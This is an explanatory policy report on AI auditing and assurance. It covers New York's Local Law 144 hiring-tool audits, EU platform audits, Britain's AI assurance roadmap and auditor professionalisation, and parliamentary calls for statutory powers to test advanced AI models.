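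Even the published reports had gaps. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the possible ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The exclusion has a sound statistical basis, since small samples give unreliable ratios, but it leaves these groups without any information about how the tools treat them.

### What the Institute recommended

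The policy paper makes six recommendations, each of which responds to a problem in New York.

| An audit law should | Problem in New York | The Institute's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Define clearly which systems it covers | Employers could declare themselves exempt | Consult workers, unions and civil society groups on the scope |
| Set standards for auditors | Firms disagreed about what an auditor may do | Separate the roles, and create a body to oversee auditors |
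| Give auditors access to data | Vendors withheld data and employers had not collected it | Require companies to supply the data |
| Choose measures that capture the risk | The test covered only race and sex, using an American convention | Develop measures for each region and type of risk, and use other methods where no number will do |
| Lead to real outcomes | Employers only had to publish | Put plain-language results in a public register, and let people challenge them |
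| Monitor and punish violations | Complaint-based enforcement and small fines | Give regulators inspection powers, serious penalties and enough staff |

The Institute still urged governments to adopt independent auditing, as it had in 2021, when it imagined a regulator ordering a platform to hire a vetted firm. New York's law had created a market for auditors, but no regulator vetted them or ordered particular audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues had already concluded in *Outsider Oversight*, published a year before the law took effect, that audits alone were unlikely to achieve accountability and that the institutions around them needed much more attention.

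A legal duty to be audited is not enough if nobody can check who it applies to or punish those who ignore it. An inspector with the power to question an employer and read its internal documents could find out whether it uses a tool, how much weight it gives the score, and whether it is hiding an audit. Larger fines would give employers less reason to stay silent. The Institute also suggested banning the sale of tools that fail a required test.

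The city would need these powers at the same time. If it had set a minimum ratio of 0.8 but could not inspect the underlying data, employers would have had even more reason to assume a 50/50 split or pick convenient rows. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both the regulated companies and their third-party auditors. Even with inspection powers, though, a regulator could not obtain data that nobody collected.

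### The case for the law

Some interviewees defended Local Law 144 as a start. One called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to come before the better ones. The law gave auditors a common test, which some praised as straightforward. Others said the law had pushed clients to write down how their systems work and to adopt better data practices. Most of these interviewees sell audits, so they have an interest in believing that audits help, but their frankness about the law's failings makes their account more credible.

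Wright and colleagues thought the law was most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need these tools at all. One employer told them it had complied by no longer using the tools for jobs in New York. This benefits candidates only if the human recruiters are less biased than the software was, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

### Enforcement since 2024

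Interviewees had doubted that the city agency could enforce the law, and some said their clients were waiting to see whether it would. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, later supported these doubts. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", citing problems in how the agency handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

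This supports the Institute's criticism of enforcement, but it also complicates the argument that the agency needed more powers. Recording complaints properly and reading published audits correctly require staff and competence rather than new legislation. The agency already had the authority to do both, and it did them badly.

The agency that enforces Local Law 144 has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. It also notes that he can issue subpoenas, but it describes that power in connection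 with the city's consumer protection law, which may not settle how far he can investigate employers under Local Law 144. If he can use subpoenas to investigate hiring tools, the city will have a better chance of distinguishing exempt employers from those that are hiding something.

### The European Union's version

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires annual independent audits. These cover the largest online platforms and search engines, which have to pay for them, so the auditor depends on the company for its fee, as in New York. But the EU requirement has stronger backing. The European Commission can investigate platforms itself and impose fines, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, by Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, explains that approved academic researchers can obtain platform data to study the risks. The auditors' task is also much harder to define than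 in New York. Platforms must assess "systemic" risks to things such as fundamental rights and democratic processes, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that researchers find it unclear when a risk becomes systemic. No single calculation like the impact ratio would cover all of these risks.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann worry that traditional audit firms will dominate this market and reduce the work to standard procedures, carried out by subcontractors on tight schedules. There is some evidence that the two laws attract different firms. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews, the management consultancies selling audits under the Digital Services Act had left Local Law 144 audits to specialist firms and lawyers. This is a problem for the Institute's recommendations, most of which would make audit laws more demanding, because a small firm will struggle to examine a global platform every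 year. Access to data and public standards might help smaller auditors compete, but broader audits give a greater advantage to firms that already have thousands of staff.

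## 2025 and 2026: relying on a market for AI assurance

The Ada Lovelace Institute had concluded from New York's experience that audit laws need stronger regulatory backing. Britain's government was putting off its own AI law and hoping that companies would pay for audits voluntarily. It wanted to build a market in AI assurance, its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance includes audits, impact assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully.

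### The government's case

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a first roadmap for an assurance industry in December 2021. Keir Starmer's government followed with its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. Its argument is mainly economic. Businesses will adopt AI sooner if someone they trust has checked it, and many cannot check it themselves. The government also thinks Britain could lead the world in this work because it is strong in both technology and professional services.

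The government valued the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it employed 12,500 people. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30% a year. These figures provide little evidence about independent auditing. The government counted 524 companies in one place and 161 assurance firms in another, and it acknowledged that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The firms it calls "third parties" also work for paying customers, so most of them are second-party auditors in the stricter sense.

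The UK government said that the quality of AI assurance on the market is "currently unclear". Several organisations certify people in AI assurance, but buyers cannot easily tell which certificates are good, and none of the issuers is accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that confirms whether organisations are competent to certify or test. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Technical standards were still developing, and assurance firms struggled to find staff with the right mix of skills.

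It weighed three ways to improve quality.

| Option | What somebody would check | Expected benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual auditor's skills | Customers can see that a firm employs qualified people | Depends on training courses and an agreed scope for the profession |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of doing bias audits | More consistent services that are easier to sell abroad | Slow and costly, and may imply agreement on methods where there is none |
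| Accreditation | The assurance firm | An official mark of competence | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

The government chose to start with the profession because it thought the market was too immature for process certification or accreditation to achieve much yet. This reasoning is a little weak, since people haven't agreed on what an AI auditor needs to know either. But a profession can begin with voluntary steps, and the government wanted to take these before considering a regulated industry body.

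None of the three options would oblige a company to have an audit or to hand over data. Assurance firms had told the government that they often could not get the information they needed, and the government cited *Code & conduct*, the Institute's 2024 policy paper, on this problem. The Institute had proposed requiring companies to supply the data. The government instead proposed to map what auditors need, turn this into best-practice guidelines, and explore "levers" for implementing them at some later date. It also mentioned secure environments in which an auditor can test a system without the company revealing confidential information. These would help companies that worry about confidentiality, but would not help an auditor whose client wants to conceal problems.

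### The consortium and the measurement centre

In June 2026, the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to build the AI assurance profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a framework of skills and competencies, and map what information auditors need. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that BCS's deputy president made a similar case for the AI industry as a whole.

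The trade body techUK, which leads the industry advisory group, describes its role as representing the companies that build, buy and deploy AI (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). The companies that auditors will examine therefore have a say in what auditors can expect to see. Companies are more likely to follow voluntary guidelines that they helped to write, but their involvement also gives them an obvious opportunity to limit that access.

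The National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement standards in Britain, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement as part of the government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In September, the centre asked for evidence on which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). A test may show how a system performed on one dataset, but a buyer also needs to know how uncertain the result is and whether it would hold in their own setting. The measurement work is probably the most useful part of the programme, because even qualified auditors will produce bad audits if their metrics are bad.

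Andy Burnham's government, which took office in the summer of 2026, appears to have kept the policy. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium, is still in charge of AI and now attends Cabinet, and the measurement centre's call for evidence came after Burnham became prime minister.

### What practitioners told the Institute

Two months before the 2025 roadmap, the Institute published a paper on the same subject, *Going pro?*, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit AI systems, evaluate models, write technical standards, or train and certify auditors. Nearly all thought some form of certification would help.

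They agreed much less on what the work consists of. All thought that assurance should help establish whether an AI system and the claims about it are trustworthy, and they broadly agreed that it takes technical, legal and risk management skills. But their methods varied so much that Groves and colleagues found "no coherent set of activities" that counts as AI assurance. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined procedure with consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

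Interviewees wanted common standards but had doubts about the existing ones, especially ISO 42001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for how organisations manage their AI. Assessors often need only confirm that a process exists, such as carrying out impact assessments, without judging its quality. One auditor said a company could comply "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Good management should reduce harm, but interviewees thought the link was weak when a company could pass with minimal effort.

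This matters for British policy because UKAS has been piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001. Accreditation would confirm that the certifier applies the standard competently but would not make the standard more demanding. However, yes-or-no checks are easy to repeat across thousands of companies, whereas two competent auditors may disagree about whether an impact assessment is thorough. Groves and colleagues concluded that the field probably needs both kinds of assessment and should be clear about what each can achieve.

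Interviewees disagreed even more about who should certify auditors. BABL AI, ForHumanity, the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Association of Algorithm Auditors already run training or certification schemes, and many interviewees suggested that their own organisation was best placed to certify auditors. They generally wanted a government or national accreditation body to back whichever scheme emerged. Experienced auditors may see no reason to get a certificate, in which case having one could become a sign of inexperience.

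A bigger problem for the government's plan is that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. The interviewees said companies might still buy it to reassure customers, to satisfy a large client, to limit legal risk, or because audited systems perform better (one auditor's claim, for which the paper gives no data). But several of these incentives depend on law. One interviewee said auditors were finding a lot of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing, which are already heavily regulated. The same person expected large companies to want assurance even where no rule requires it, because they fear fines from financial regulators or exclusion from markets under the EU's AI Act. If governments deregulate, some of this demand will presumably disappear.

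### Volvo and Volkswagen

Groves and colleagues use two car companies to show how much market incentives can achieve. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959. Volvo waived its patent rights and ran crash tests to show that the belt protected people, and other manufacturers adopted it. British law required manufacturers to fit seatbelts from 1965, and wearing them became compulsory in stages, in 1983 and 1991. Volvo built its brand on safety. The example suggests that a company can profit from proving its product safe and that regulation can follow once the solution exists.

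The counter-example is Volkswagen, which marketed its diesel cars as low-emission but had installed software that reduced their emissions during tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed this in 2015. Groves and colleagues conclude that companies can use their own assurance to cover up unethical practices, so assurance needs to be backed by accountability and enforcement.

The Volvo case offers only limited support for a voluntary market. Seatbelts usually protect the person who buys the car, so safety sells. An employer that buys a hiring tool suffers little if the tool is unfair to applicants, and the applicants cannot choose another tool. Even for seatbelts, legislators decided they could not leave use to individual choice. The Volkswagen case goes beyond internal assurance, because the company also cheated on a regulator's official tests. Tests backed by law can therefore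 fail too, but the regulator was able to investigate and penalise the company once it found out.

### How far the Institute retreated

The Institute's recommendations changed more than its view of the problem. In 2021 it wanted regulators to have powers to inspect platforms, and in 2024 it called for inspection powers, serious penalties and a duty on companies to supply data. The seven recommendations in *Going pro?* include none of these measures. They cover skills, modular certificates, better standards, an ethical professional culture, and help for companies that want to adopt assurance, such as subsidies for small firms.

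Much of the paper's discussion of enforcement also concerns auditors rather than the companies they audit. Two interviewees suggested that regulators could discipline auditors who violate professional norms. That might deter auditors from flattering clients, but it would not affect companies that refuse to hire an auditor. The call for enforcement that follows the Volkswagen example names investors as the only specific group that should act.

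The Institute's treatment of independence has also shifted. *Auditing Work*, its 2024 paper, treated auditors' existing relationships with clients as a threat to their independence. *Going pro?* suggests that auditors start with what companies care about, which is whether the product works, and then build relationships that may allow them to address other risks. This might get more systems examined, but an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason not to press clients too hard.

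The Institute seems to have lowered its expectations of government for *Going pro?* without changing its view of what assurance needs. The paper examines how to professionalise auditing while governments are deregulating, and it treats market incentives as what remains when legal ones weaken. It warns that these incentives may be too weak or diffuse, and that good intentions can erode under pressure from clients. The Institute also kept engaging with legislators. The witness list in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) shows that Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy and a contributor to *Going pro?*, appeared before the parliamentary committee in October 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that expert witnesses told the inquiry the government's approach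 would fail.

### Whether to build the profession first

New York's experience is a good argument for building the profession first, because the city required audits before anyone had agreed who was qualified to do them. A regulator that wants to send in a vetted firm, as the Institute proposed in 2021, first needs criteria for vetting firms. A map of the information auditors need could later become a legal list of what companies must hand over. One of the *Going pro?* interviewees wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027 because that would leave a couple of years to prepare. If legislation never comes, British companies that want audits will at least have better auditors.

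The government could also create demand for assurance without a new law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, help set requirements for assurance in critical national infrastructure. UKAS could then certify firms that meet them, and public bodies would have a list of suppliers to hire. This is more promising than relying on customers' goodwill, because a supplier that refuses an audit can lose a contract, but it would not reach companies that sell nothing to the state.

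The opposing argument is that an auditing profession produces certificates of little value when audits are voluntary. The company decides whether to hire an auditor, which one to hire and what to have examined. If buyers cannot tell whether a certificate reflects a rigorous audit, auditors have little reason to offer one, because rigorous audits cost more and annoy clients. Many interviewees feared that yes-or-no standards would lead to "compliance-washing". The public may also be easy to mislead. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. Ministers could then point to a growing number of certificates as a reason not to legislate.

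Which argument is right depends mostly on what follows the preparation. The 2025 roadmap sets no date or condition for making audits compulsory, and even its future guidelines on sharing information have no legal force. The companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, much as employers in New York had reason not to publish bad results. Training auditors seems worthwhile, but it does not provide oversight of those companies.

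### The most capable models

Certifying auditors is harder still for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. An auditor knows roughly what to test in a hiring tool, which does one job, but a foundation model has too many uses to test them all and may answer the same question differently each time. *Going pro?* notes that a test result may no longer hold once the developer updates the model, citing *Under the radar?* (2024), the Institute's study of how developers and others evaluate these models. One interviewee thought that methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certificate in the older methods could go out of date quickly.

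Even the British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models before release since 2023 and found dozens of vulnerabilities, cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), American officials wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House reversed its request in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

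Companies now release models so often that a tester can miss one entirely in seventeen days. A British law would only partly solve the problem, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much more trouble requiring tests of a model that an American company uses only internally.

Voluntary access can also leave the public unable to check the results. A developer might give an outside evaluator internal data but refuse to let it publish the most informative parts, arguing that they would help competitors. That could be a good reason, but a regulator with statutory powers could still read the evidence in confidence, whereas under a voluntary arrangement the company decides who sees it.

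### What Parliament's committees want

Two parliamentary committees called for legal powers in the autumn of 2026. In Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, MPs and peers asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's summary of its proposals, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), points out that regulators currently lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. Under its proposals:

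- systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them
- developers as well as users would have to look for risks and deal with them
- organisations would have to disclose their use of AI systems that significantly affect people
- a single independent regulator would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish violations

Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that ministers had promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models and had still not introduced a bill. The committee's proposals go well beyond that promise. They also fit the Institute's earlier demands better than the assurance roadmap does, because under prior approval a company could not sell its product without the testers' assessment and so would have a reason to cooperate with them. The committee had heard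 from the Institute, but it also held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached similar conclusions about the most capable models. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and any power to halt deployment. The committee thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. But it stressed that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's.

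Regulators warned against expecting too much from new powers. At a hearing in February 2026, they asked for more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI. A new one would need people who can test advanced models, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as assurance firms and AI companies, which can usually pay more.
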